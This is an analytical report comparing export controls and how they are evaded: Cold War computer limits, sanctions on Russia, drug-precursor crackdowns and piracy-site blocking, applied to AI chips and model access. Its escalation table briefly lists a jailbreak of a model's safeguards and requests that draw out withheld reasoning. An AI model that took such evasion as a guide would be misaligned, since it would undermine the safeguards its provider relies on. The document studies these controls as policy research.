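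A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a single large computer. Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster did not match a single machine, while the State Department argued that clusters had made control impossible. Both could be right about different users. With more labour and time, a well-staffed weapons laboratory could still get its result despite the control.

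The government often raised the limit on weak evidence. It justified the increase to 190,000 Mtops by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. GAO also found that computers below the new limit could do 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing. Officials admitted that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military use.

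The industry correctly predicted the trend, although it was wrong about 2002. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement approved a different measure to replace Mtops.

### How AI chips differ from Cold War computers

Consumer hardware can exceed the chip limits too, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card did. BIS treats gaming chips more leniently than data-centre chips, a distinction that the Mtops limit didn't make. It helps that gaming cards lack the high-bandwidth memory and fast connections of data-centre chips. But if the TPP limit stays at 4,800 while ordinary chips improve, it will eventually restrict a lot of harmless trade, as the limits of the early 1990s did.

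Demand for computing power has also changed. Many of the military problems that Goodman and colleagues examined needed a roughly fixed amount. Designing a particular aircraft took no more computing in 2000 than in 1990, so once cheap computers could do the work, the control on expensive ones lost its purpose. The largest AI projects have instead used more computing as chips improved. A control can therefore keep restricting frontier work even as last year's capabilities become cheap enough for anyone to reproduce.

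The machine tools are also a poor guide to AI chips because so few were needed. Eight were enough to equip a propeller factory, but that many AI chips fill only one server. Smugglers have to succeed thousands of times to supply a large training cluster, so officials who catch only some shipments still reduce its size.

### Measuring trade that goes missing

Russia needed much smaller and cheaper goods. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and others banned exports to Russia of advanced electronics, industrial machinery, luxury goods and much else. China and Turkey did not join them. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia suddenly began to buy far more from Europe. These three countries have few customs checks on their trade with Russia because all four belong to the Eurasian Economic Union.

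Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, measured how much of this was sanctioned trade on a new route. They used monthly export figures from January 2017 to December 2023, divided into several thousand product groups, of which 2,182 were wholly or partly under EU sanctions. Their main equation is

log(exports) = β × (after sanctions × type of product × group of countries) + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + error.

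The three α terms account for a country's usual demand for a product, worldwide changes in trade in that product, and changes in the country's total demand. The β term is the extra change in sanctioned goods sent to the suspect countries after the sanctions began.

Suppose that monthly exports of sanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan rose from $1 million to $3 million and exports of other goods there rose from $1 million to $2 million, while in other countries the two categories grew at the same rate. Kyrgyz customers may have become richer, which would explain a doubling. The method therefore counts only the growth in sanctioned goods beyond that doubling, which is a factor of 3/2, or 50 per cent. This is cautious, because many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, and some of the unsanctioned goods were probably also going there.

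EU and British exports to Russia more than halved. Exports of sanctioned goods fell further than those of other goods, by an extra 26 per cent for luxury goods and 89 per cent for industrial goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by about 25 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. This difference did not exist before March 2022, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

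Chupilkin and colleagues then compared the exports European countries reported with the imports the neighbours reported. Before the invasion, the two sets of figures nearly matched. In 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe for the three countries and never appeared in their import records. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95 per cent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2022. The most likely explanation is that trucks crossing Russia on the way to Central Asia unloaded there. About half of the suspicious trade seems to have worked this way, which saved the cost of carrying the goods to Kyrgyzstan and back.

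The extra sanctioned goods sent to the three neighbours came to less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct EU and British exports to Russia. Usov presented an early version of the research for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, with which all three economists are affiliated, in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, and called the scale "limited". But the new route replaced over half of the lost trade in more than 450 product groups, and all of it in portable computers. China and Turkey filled more of the gap than the neighbours did, by selling their own goods.

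Official trade figures don't capture outright smuggling, and a partly sanctioned product group also contains legal goods. The study is therefore better evidence of when and where trade shifted than of how many military parts Russia received.

### From transit bans to bank sanctions

The EU at first allowed goods bound for other countries to cross Russia. In February 2023 it banned this for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and in June it extended the ban to industrial goods. Losses of dual-use goods in transit then fell relative to losses of other goods, but they did not stop. The ban also hurt honest traders in landlocked countries such as Kyrgyzstan, which have few land routes to Europe other than through Russia.

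In 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a Common High Priority List of goods that Ukraine kept finding in Russian weapons. Since February 2024 it has contained 50 customs codes in four tiers. The first tier has four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia can't make well. The other tiers include capacitors, transceivers, ball bearings and machine tools. Sanctions law covers thousands of products, and the short list helps exporters, customs officers and banks decide which shipments to check first.

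Since March 20, 2024, the EU has required exporters of the most sensitive goods to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in contracts with buyers outside a group of partner countries. It did so because exporters can't be sure what a customer in a region such as Central Asia will do with a part, and EU law doesn't bind that customer. The clause makes re-export to Russia a breach of contract and must provide a remedy, such as ending the contract or a financial penalty. However, the exporter has to discover the breach, and a front company set up for one deal has little to lose.

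The strongest measure targeted payments. On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that allowed the US Treasury to punish any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even if the bank didn't know what the money was for. The Treasury could freeze the bank's assets or close the accounts at American banks that it used to make payments in dollars. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of military industry to include nearly everyone it had sanctioned over Russia.

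Such a threat works without many punishments. A hypothetical Turkish bank that handles $100 million of payments for exports to Russia and charges 1 per cent earns $1 million a year. If its dollar business is worth $100 million to it, even a 1 per cent chance of losing that business cancels the gain. A smuggler can profit at a much higher risk of punishment, because the smuggler stands to lose only one cargo and a fine.

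Chupilkin and colleagues had already found signs that banks made a difference. Exporters of some goods usually insist on a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay and the seller's bank confirms it, and both banks must check the customers. Sanctioned exports to Russia's neighbours rose much less for those goods. The study's data end in December 2023, so they can't show the new threat's effect.

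Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. China's fell by about 16 per cent in March, the first drop since mid-2022. Importers reported that large Chinese banks were returning payments or holding them for weeks. These figures cover all goods, including harmless trade that frightened banks refused. Traders then turned to small regional banks with no American business and to agents who charged a commission, and China's exports to Russia rose slightly over 2024 as a whole. They fell by about a tenth in 2025, but much of that was because Russians bought fewer Chinese cars. The United States sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025, and the EU listed two small Chinese banks that July.

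### What Russia got and what it paid

The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics has tracked Russia's imports of these goods from customs records. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), it reported that Russia imported $8.8 billion of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the full-scale invasion. Imports of a wider group of critical components were down 29 per cent. Both had dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered.

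These figures are for spending, and Russia was paying more for each item. If prices had risen by 40 per cent on average, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean a 36 per cent fall in quantity (0.9/1.4 = 0.64). Critics who cite the small fall in spending as proof that the sanctions failed therefore overlook part of the sanctions' effect.

Chupilkin and colleagues estimated the change in prices by dividing the value of each export flow by its quantity and comparing the result with prices on other routes.

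| Route | Change in average price |
|---|---|
| EU to Russia | up 11% |
| EU to the three neighbours | up 3% |
| China to Russia | no significant change overall; up an extra 10 to 15% for dual-use and industrial goods |
| China to the three neighbours | up 7% |
| Turkey to Russia | up about 20% |
| Turkey to the three neighbours | up about 11% |
| The three neighbours to Russia | up about 70% |

European sellers charged little extra for goods bound for Central Asia, and the large increase came when intermediaries resold the goods to Russia. Part of the 70 per cent may reflect better goods, since a Kyrgyz trader who switches from selling Russia cheap cables to selling it German machine parts will charge a higher average price even without a markup. Later estimates for China are higher. BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, found in 2025 that the prices of export-controlled goods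 that China sold to Russia had risen by an average of 87 per cent since 2021, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere. On those figures, Russian buyers paid roughly 70 per cent more than they would have without the sanctions.

The delay was short, as the new routes took two to four months to establish. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours were already rising in April 2022. Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia dipped in March and April but had recovered by the summer. The bank threat caused further delays in 2024, but most lasted only weeks.

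The routes to Russia have kept shifting since. IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* says that shipments of some priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025. Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that shipments through Armenia nearly stopped that year as Armenia drew closer to the United States. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed banning sales of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to a whole country that serves as a route, which would be the first use of its power to do so.

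### How Russia's case differs from China's

Most of the chips in Russian weapons are old, cheap and common. Manufacturers sell them by the billion for cars and washing machines through thousands of distributors, and a year's supply for a missile factory would fit in a few crates. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a few designers, go mainly to data centres and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Their sellers can more easily notice a strange order, but traders in Southeast Asia have still diverted many servers to China.

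Russia could also buy from China, a large industrial neighbor that was willing to supply it. China can't buy chips as good as Nvidia's from another country, so it has to make its own. Russia's easy replacement of European goods is therefore weak evidence that China can replace American ones.

China is better protected than Russia against pressure on banks. The threat worked on Turkish and Chinese banks because trade with Russia was a small part of their business. A Chinese technology company that buys AI chips is among its bank's most valuable customers, and cutting off a major Chinese bank would disrupt world trade far beyond chips. The United States could more easily threaten banks in Malaysia or Singapore that handle payments for intermediaries. Court records suggest these banks might find suspicious payments, since Chinese money often paid for goods that supposedly had another buyer.

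Higher chip prices also matter more for AI than for weapons. If a $1 million missile contains 50 foreign chips at $20 each, doubling their price adds $1,000, or 0.1 per cent, to the missile's cost. No army would give up the missile over that. A company that wants 100,000 AI chips at $35,000 each needs $3.5 billion, and a 50 per cent markup adds another $1.75 billion. With its original budget, it could buy only two-thirds as many chips.

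## Two measured crackdowns: drug precursors and pirate websites

Customs data can show trade moving to a new route, but they rarely show how much of a banned good reached its users. In two other fields, researchers could track use itself month by month, before and after a crackdown, and compare it with something the crackdown barely affected. In 1995 US authorities shut down two major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Between 2012 and 2014 British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate film sites, first one and then dozens at a time.

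### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug. Methamphetamine makers often used ephedrine, which companies also sold lawfully in medicines. A new American law allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors.

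Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied what happened next in California. They combined price and purity data with records of hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and urine tests of people the police had arrested. Before the closures, prices and purity had been stable and use had been rising steadily. Other drugs served as the comparison, because a change in how hospitals or police worked would probably have shown up in the figures for heroin and cocaine too. The comparisons and recovery times below come from a 2025 review of the research, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*

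| Measure | Change | Same measure for other drugs | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Not reported | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Not reported | Within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | No change for marijuana, heroin or cocaine; slight rise for alcohol | Within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | No change | Within 18 months |
| Positive tests among arrested people | Down 55% | No change | Not reported |
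| Felony arrests | Down 50% | No change for heroin or cocaine; rise for marijuana | Within 18 months |

"Recovery" means a return to roughly the earlier level, and 18 months is an upper limit. Another study in the review found that Californian hospital admissions were rising again after six months. An official judging only by price would have thought the market was back to normal by September 1995, when the drug on sale was still weaker than before and fewer users were ending up in hospital.

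Use fell about as much as the economics of deterrence would predict. At the elasticity of −0.5 that Becker and colleagues suggested for illegal drugs, tripling the price cuts purchases by 42 per cent and raises buyers' total spending by 73 per cent. The higher spending may help explain why Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial drop in property or violent crime. The match is only rough, because purity also fell and the price stayed high for just a few months.

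A temporary shock can still do some good. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, hospitals would have avoided four and a half months' worth of cases. Whether that justifies the effort depends on how often the authorities can repeat the shock. Dobkin and Nicosia credited the result to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and warned that it might be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered suppliers, in a conclusion that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*.

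### New chemicals and new countries

American precursor rules followed Kane's sequence, with each round covering products that the last had left out. According to Giommoni and colleagues, Californian hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell by 35 per cent after a 1989 law on wholesale trade, by 48 per cent after the 1995 rules and by 53 per cent after another round in 1997. A round in 1996 had no measurable effect, perhaps because it covered products that large producers seldom used. So a new rule could still work after an earlier one had succeeded, as long as officials found the chemical that producers had moved to.

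The review covers 26 studies of 37 measures and judges 14 of the measures effective: both closures of companies that supplied drug makers, five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, and seven of the 25 rules on retail sales. The retail figure is too generous, because it includes some rules that reduced the number of small laboratories without making the drug scarcer. The review also probably counts one success twice. It lists the 1995 law and the 1995 closures separately, but the falls in Californian hospital admissions that researchers attributed to each, 48 per cent for the law and 50 per cent for the closures, are almost certainly the same fall.

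Mississippi shows the weakness of retail rules. In 2010 the state began to require a prescription for medicines containing pseudoephedrine, another precursor. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a weighted combination of other states that had shown similar trends until then. Police found 77 per cent fewer small laboratories than the comparison implied, but the price of methamphetamine didn't change, most likely because users bought from producers elsewhere.

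By then many of those producers were in Mexico. In a 2023 study summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that American state controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Imports then grew from about 60 per cent of the market to between 75 and 85 per cent in the areas nearest the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest away. The extra imports offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase the controls would otherwise have caused. Prices still rose by about a third near the border and by 40 to 55 per cent far from it. An earlier study in the same review found no effect on prices, so the size of the remaining increase is uncertain.

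Mexico tightened its own rules from 2005 and in 2007 closed a company that was diverting chemicals. This closure had larger and longer-lasting effects than the American one. Treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 per cent and had only partly recovered by 2013. The two closures are the strongest evidence that shutting a dominant supplier works better than regulating thousands of pharmacies, although two cases can't establish how often it works.

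Producers eventually adapted again by making the drug from different starting materials. Some chemical makers now design precursors to fall outside the lists of controlled substances, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits on chips. Cheap, potent Mexican methamphetamine spread across North America during the 2010s and displaced the American product, according to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*. Seizures in Pennsylvania rose sixteenfold between 2008 and 2023, according to DEA figures in *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. Seizures depend partly on how hard police look, but prices fell and potency rose in the same period, which suggests that supply increased.

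Controls can also change who runs the trade. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) examines the Czech Republic, where most producers were small. After the government restricted precursors, arrests and non-fatal poisonings didn't fall, but organised criminals and foreign suppliers became more involved in the market. Small producers had bought medicines from pharmacies, whereas the organised groups could bring in chemicals from neighbouring countries with looser rules.

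The longest-lasting effect in the review concerns cocaine. In 2006 the United States restricted a chemical that producers used to purify the drug. The price of cocaine then doubled, and past-year use fell by 32 per cent and showed little recovery for years afterwards. Giommoni and colleagues suggest this is because cocaine makers have fewer substitute chemicals and can't easily move production. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three studies, two of them by largely the same team, and other things may have disrupted the cocaine trade at the time. A good test, proposed in the review, is to check whether other countries that buy South American cocaine had a shortage too, as they should have if the chemical rule caused it.

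### Blocking one site, then 19, then 53

In April 2012 a court ordered Britain's six largest internet providers, which served 98 per cent of the market, to stop connecting customers to The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. Courts ordered blocks on 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The films stayed online, and a determined viewer could still reach them through another pirate site, a copy of a blocked one, or a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

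*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The data for the 2014 blocks covered 24,620 individuals over seven months. For the two earlier rounds of blocking, the company released only averages for ten groups of at least 200 users each.

Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, there was no untouched population to compare with. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, their model is

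log(expected visits) = user's usual level + a × after + b × (after × earlier visits to blocked sites).

"After" is 1 once the blocks are in place and 0 before. The coefficient a measures changes that affected everybody, such as the growth of Netflix, and b measures the extra change for each monthly visit a person made to the blocked sites before the blocks. For paid streaming in 2014, b was 0.0104, so someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month made about 11 per cent more visits to paid services than they would have without the blocks.

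| Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPN services | Paid streaming | Overall rise in paid streaming among affected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Torrent sites up 0.2% | Up 1.1% | No significant change | None that lasted |
| 19 (2013) | File-hosting sites down 1.4%; no fall for torrent sites | Up 4.5% | Up 1.3% | 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Down 1.2% | No significant change | Up 1.0 to 1.7% | 7 to 12% |

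The middle columns give the change for each monthly visit made to the blocked sites before the block. Torrent sites help users exchange files directly with one another, while file-hosting sites store the files.

The blocks cut visits to the 53 sites by 88 per cent, but their effect on lawful viewing was much smaller. Affected users made an extra 0.16 to 0.25 visits a month to paid services, or about one every four to six months. The averages that Danaher and colleagues publish imply that the same people made roughly six fewer visits a month to blocked sites, so only one lost visit in every 25 to 40 was replaced by a lawful one. People don't watch a film on every visit to a pirate site, but most of the lost piracy evidently didn't become paid viewing. The blocks also raised the chance that an affected non-subscriber would subscribe to a paid service by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

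Film studios want blocking to raise sales, as it modestly did here. An export control is meant to reduce the total that reaches the buyer, so the more relevant finding is that the 2014 blocks also reduced visits to unblocked pirate sites. However, heavy users' visits to those sites were already declining before the blocks, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of this effect.

The contrast between 2012 and the later years is suggestive but not conclusive. The estimate for The Pirate Bay is imprecise. For someone who had visited the site 20 times a month, it is consistent with anything from a 4 per cent fall in paid streaming to a 10 per cent rise. The 2013 estimate per visit is about nine times as large, but it rests on ten groups and is not significant at the usual level under a stricter test (p = 0.08). Other things changed besides the number of blocked sites. Netflix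 had opened in Britain in January 2012, months before the first block, and by late 2013 people who gave up on piracy had a better-known alternative. Blocking 53 sites also did not have a clearly larger effect than blocking 19.

### Why blocking many routes at once might work

Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations. Viewers might have taken a large round of blocks as a sign that piracy was becoming riskier, or they might have found it harder to locate another site they trusted. Fear of the risk should have reduced all kinds of piracy, but in 2013 visits fell for file-hosting sites and not for torrent sites. That pattern fits the second explanation better, because several of the blocked sites were directories of links to file-hosting sites. Losing them made those files harder to find but made no difference to people who used torrents.

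The effort of finding a new site also explains why the effect might appear only beyond a certain point. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier paper on the 2014 blocks, raised this idea. If each viewer knows three pirate sites and the authorities block a share q of all such sites at random, the chance that a viewer loses all three is q³.

- If they block 10 per cent of sites, 0.1 per cent of viewers lose every site they know.
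- At 50 per cent, 12.5 per cent do.
- At 90 per cent, 73 per cent do.

Most of the effect therefore comes from the last few blocks. Closing the same sites one by one also weakens the effect, because a viewer who loses one still has two others and can look for a replacement before the next closure. An AI company that suspends resellers of its model one at a time likewise gives their customers time to look for another.

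The drug closures worked differently. Two companies had supplied so much of the market that closing them left producers unable to find enough ingredients elsewhere. This large shock faded as the higher price drew in other suppliers.

### Replications and contrary results

Other studies of single sites mostly agree with the 2012 result. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after providers there blocked The Pirate Bay. When German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular directory of links, its users moved to other sites, new directories appeared and lawful viewing didn't rise. But closing Megaupload, which stored the files itself, increased digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. Removing the stored files seems to work better than removing one way of reaching them.

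Brazil is a partial exception. In November 2015, police closed MegafilmesHD, a directory of links and the country's most visited pirate site. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users, using the 60 per cent who had never visited the site as a comparison group. After the closure, its former users visited similar pirate sites 20 per cent more often and Netflix 6 per cent more often. Closing a single site can therefore increase lawful viewing somewhat if the site was unusually convenient, as this one was for people who wanted films in Portuguese. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price.

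Later rounds of multi-site blocking increased lawful viewing by amounts similar to Britain's. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports increases of 8.1 per cent after blocks in India in 2019, 3.1 per cent after blocks there in 2020, and 5.2 per cent after blocks in Brazil in 2021. Some users also moved to pirate sites that remained open, unlike in Britain in 2014.

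These replications are not fully independent. Danaher, Smith or both worked on the British, Indian and Brazilian studies, and their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*). The methods are open to inspection and some of the results are unwelcome to the industry, but a study by another team would be more persuasive.

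The British data also end three months after each round of blocks, so they don't show whether viewers had found new pirate sites a year later. Methamphetamine prices took four months to return to normal, so a study of that market with the same follow-up would have ended before they did.

### Limits of the comparison

Both markets depend on constant resupply. A methamphetamine user needs more within days and a film viewer wants something new each week, so an interruption affects them almost at once. An AI chip works for years, so stopping all smuggling for 18 months would slow a Chinese company's growth without taking away any of the computing power it already had.

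Recovery times don't apply directly to chip controls either. The 18 months that drug makers needed is a reasonable guide to how quickly smugglers might replace a lost route, and Russia's importers needed only two to four months. But it is little help in estimating how long it would take to replace the chips themselves. Many factories can make a simple chemical, whereas Chinese companies still couldn't produce high-bandwidth memory in volume almost two years after the United States restricted it. The cocaine result, if it holds up, is closer to that situation than the methamphetamine result is.

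The buyers differ as well. A film viewer gives up after a few failed searches because a film is worth little, and each viewer has to search alone. A large company can pay specialists to look for a supplier of chips and then use what they find for thousands of machines, so making suppliers harder to find should discourage it far less. The Chinese government has also subsidised a new industry for a decade and can threaten to cut off rare earths unless the rules change, neither of which drug makers or film viewers can do.

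A laboratory needs to download an open-weight model only once, so it doesn't depend on resupply. British viewers, by contrast, had to find a working site each time they wanted a new film, so every block could discourage them.

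## What speeds or slows escalation in AI supply chains

For most AI controls the strongest evidence is a set of dates, whereas researchers could track drug use and film viewing month by month. The table lists cases where one AI control followed another after evasion, avoidance or substitution. Intervals run from calendar month to calendar month, and a blank means the figure is unknown.

| Control | Response | Next control | Months between | Measured effect |
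|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, October 2022 | A800 and H800 | Density limits, October 2023 | 12 | Nvidia's best chip for China fell from 15,824 to 2,368 TPP |
| Licences for chips to China, October 2022 | Buying through third countries | Licences for 43 countries, October 2023 | 12 | |
| Density limits, October 2023 | H20 | Licence for the H20, April 2025 (eased in July) | 18 | |
| Chip limits, October 2022 | Chinese processors with imported memory | Memory control, December 2024 | 26 | |
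| Licences for 43 countries, October 2023 | Smuggling through Southeast Asia | Licences for five more countries, November 2026 | 37 | |
| Ban on making Huawei's chips, September 2020 | TSMC dies reach Huawei | Order to TSMC, November 2024 | 50 | |
| Chip limits, October 2022 | Renting chips abroad | Limit on rented computing power, November 2026 | 49 | |
| OpenAI's sign-up limits, November 2022 | Accounts opened with foreign details | Block on API requests from China, July 2024 | 20 | |
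| Block on API requests, July 2024 | Access through third parties | ID checks on organisations, April 2025 | 9 | |
| Anthropic's location rule | Subsidiaries in permitted countries | Ownership ban, September 2025 | | |
| Ownership ban, September 2025 | False accounts and resellers | Photo ID and selfie checks, April 2026 | 7 | Resale price still about a tenth of the official price a month later |
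| Summaries in place of full reasoning | Requests that draw out the rest | Limits on editing conversations, September 2026 | | |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 | A jailbreak | US licence order, June 2026 | | Fable 5 unavailable for over two weeks |

### Physical and digital controls

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models. They make no claim about pace, but it seems to follow that controls on chips should need revising less often. At first sight, the table is consistent with this. The median interval is 22 months for chips, memory and chipmaking (six intervals) and 9 months for access to models (three known intervals).

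Controls on digital services have not always tightened faster than controls on physical chips. BIS revised its chip limits after 12 months, while OpenAI took 20 months to block API requests from China, even though the block required no new law or customs enforcement. BIS took 49 months to limit rented computing power, which is delivered over the internet. By contrast, officials sent TSMC an order just one month after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor.

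The dates may depend more on who writes a control than on what it covers. A company can change its terms of service in a day. A government can also act quickly when it writes to one company, as it did with TSMC and Anthropic, but a rule for a whole industry takes longer because it has more details to settle and more opponents. The table can't show which matters more, because governments wrote all the physical controls and companies wrote nearly all the digital ones.

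The sample is also so small that one more digital interval of 20 months or longer would raise the digital median from 9 months to 14.5. It is biased because it leaves out cases where people got around a control and no further control followed. The intervals in the older cases also overlap. American precursor rules came one to six years apart, and British courts ordered rounds of website blocking 19 and 12 months apart.

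The difference in speed is clearer among evaders. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, while traders needed two to four months to open new routes to Russia. One exception is Nvidia, which was offering the A800 about a month after the first chip limits.

### Few makers

If only a few companies make an input, officials can restrict it by instructing those companies, and a buyer they refuse has no other supplier, so the control should need less revision. The shares below for contract chipmaking come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and those for memory from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* describes the market for lithography machines. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026)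 summarises an estimate of Nvidia's share by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns the world's AI chips.

| Link in the chain | Largest companies | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, all kinds of chip | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML is the only maker | 2026 |
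| Immersion lithography, the best type China can buy | ASML dominates; Nikon is the only other major maker | 2026 |
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia over 60% | January 2026 |
| Ownership of AI chips, by computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | Fourth quarter of 2025 |

TSMC's share of the foundry market depends on how analysts define that market. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts it at 73 per cent, up from 65 per cent two years earlier. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) expects only 44 per cent for 2026, because its total includes companies that manufacture their own designs. Neither figure is TSMC's share of AI chips alone.

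High-bandwidth memory is the best evidence that controls work better when few companies make a product. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that Counterpoint counts, and no Chinese company was making it in volume almost two years after the American control. SK Hynix's share fell from 64 to 50 per cent in a year while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 per cent, but officials still deal with the same three companies.

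TSMC is the main evidence against the view that concentrated supply makes chip controls harder to evade. It was the world's dominant foundry when it made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei. When one company is the sole supplier, buyers need to deceive only that company. Concentration also gave Nvidia the money and engineers to design a new chip for each new limit.

TSMC's lead at the newest processes may also be narrowing. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market before TSMC. American officials could still restrict both companies, since Intel is based in the United States and Samsung in an allied country, but the officials would have more designers and customers to check.

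### Servicing, software and power

A buyer who needs regular maintenance depends on the seller long after the sale. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that a ban on servicing would do more harm to Chinese chipmakers than a ban on new machines, because lithography tools deteriorate quickly without upkeep. Maintenance and upgrades brought in €2.76 billion, or 30 per cent, of ASML's €9.33 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Replacing the machines would take years, since ASML took thirteen years to turn a working prototype of its extreme ultraviolet technology into a product.

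The effects of a full servicing ban are not yet known. The Match Act would ban servicing of immersion lithography machines in China, but a long delay before the ban took effect would let Chinese factories stockpile spare parts, as they did with memory.

AI chips depend much less on their maker. Smuggled servers have kept working in China without Nvidia's help, and Nvidia's location software can't switch a chip off. The seller's software is convenient, but a determined user can usually do without it. In the 1990s, weapons laboratories with enough staff could run clusters without a manufacturer's software.

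Electricity use makes large sites easier to find. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, but the 757 that a provider can rent to restricted customers draw only about 1.1 megawatts. Officials who find a site may still be unable to stop it. According to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026), Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including tenders and building contracts, and found projects worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power supplies, which American officials don't control.

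### The size of training clusters

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, whereas a Soviet propeller factory needed only a handful of machines. Officials can therefore set an AI project back without catching every shipment.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute only partly support this argument. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure Epoch labels speculative. It would take 757 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 53 years to do that much work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could finish in a little over seven months. Kimi scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general capability and Grok scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

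A limit on clusters can thus hold back a company that wants to be first, but a company willing to follow six months later may need very little compute. Each of these figures covers only one training run, though, and a laboratory also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving its users.

### Margins, middlemen and rented chips

High resale margins should attract new smugglers each time officials close a route. Russia's experience is consistent with this, as prices of goods resold by its neighbours rose by about 70 per cent and new routes opened within months. The trade in Claude accounts is a counterexample, because resellers do good business while charging far less than Anthropic. High margins can also indicate effective enforcement, as when the price of methamphetamine tripled and hospital admissions halved.

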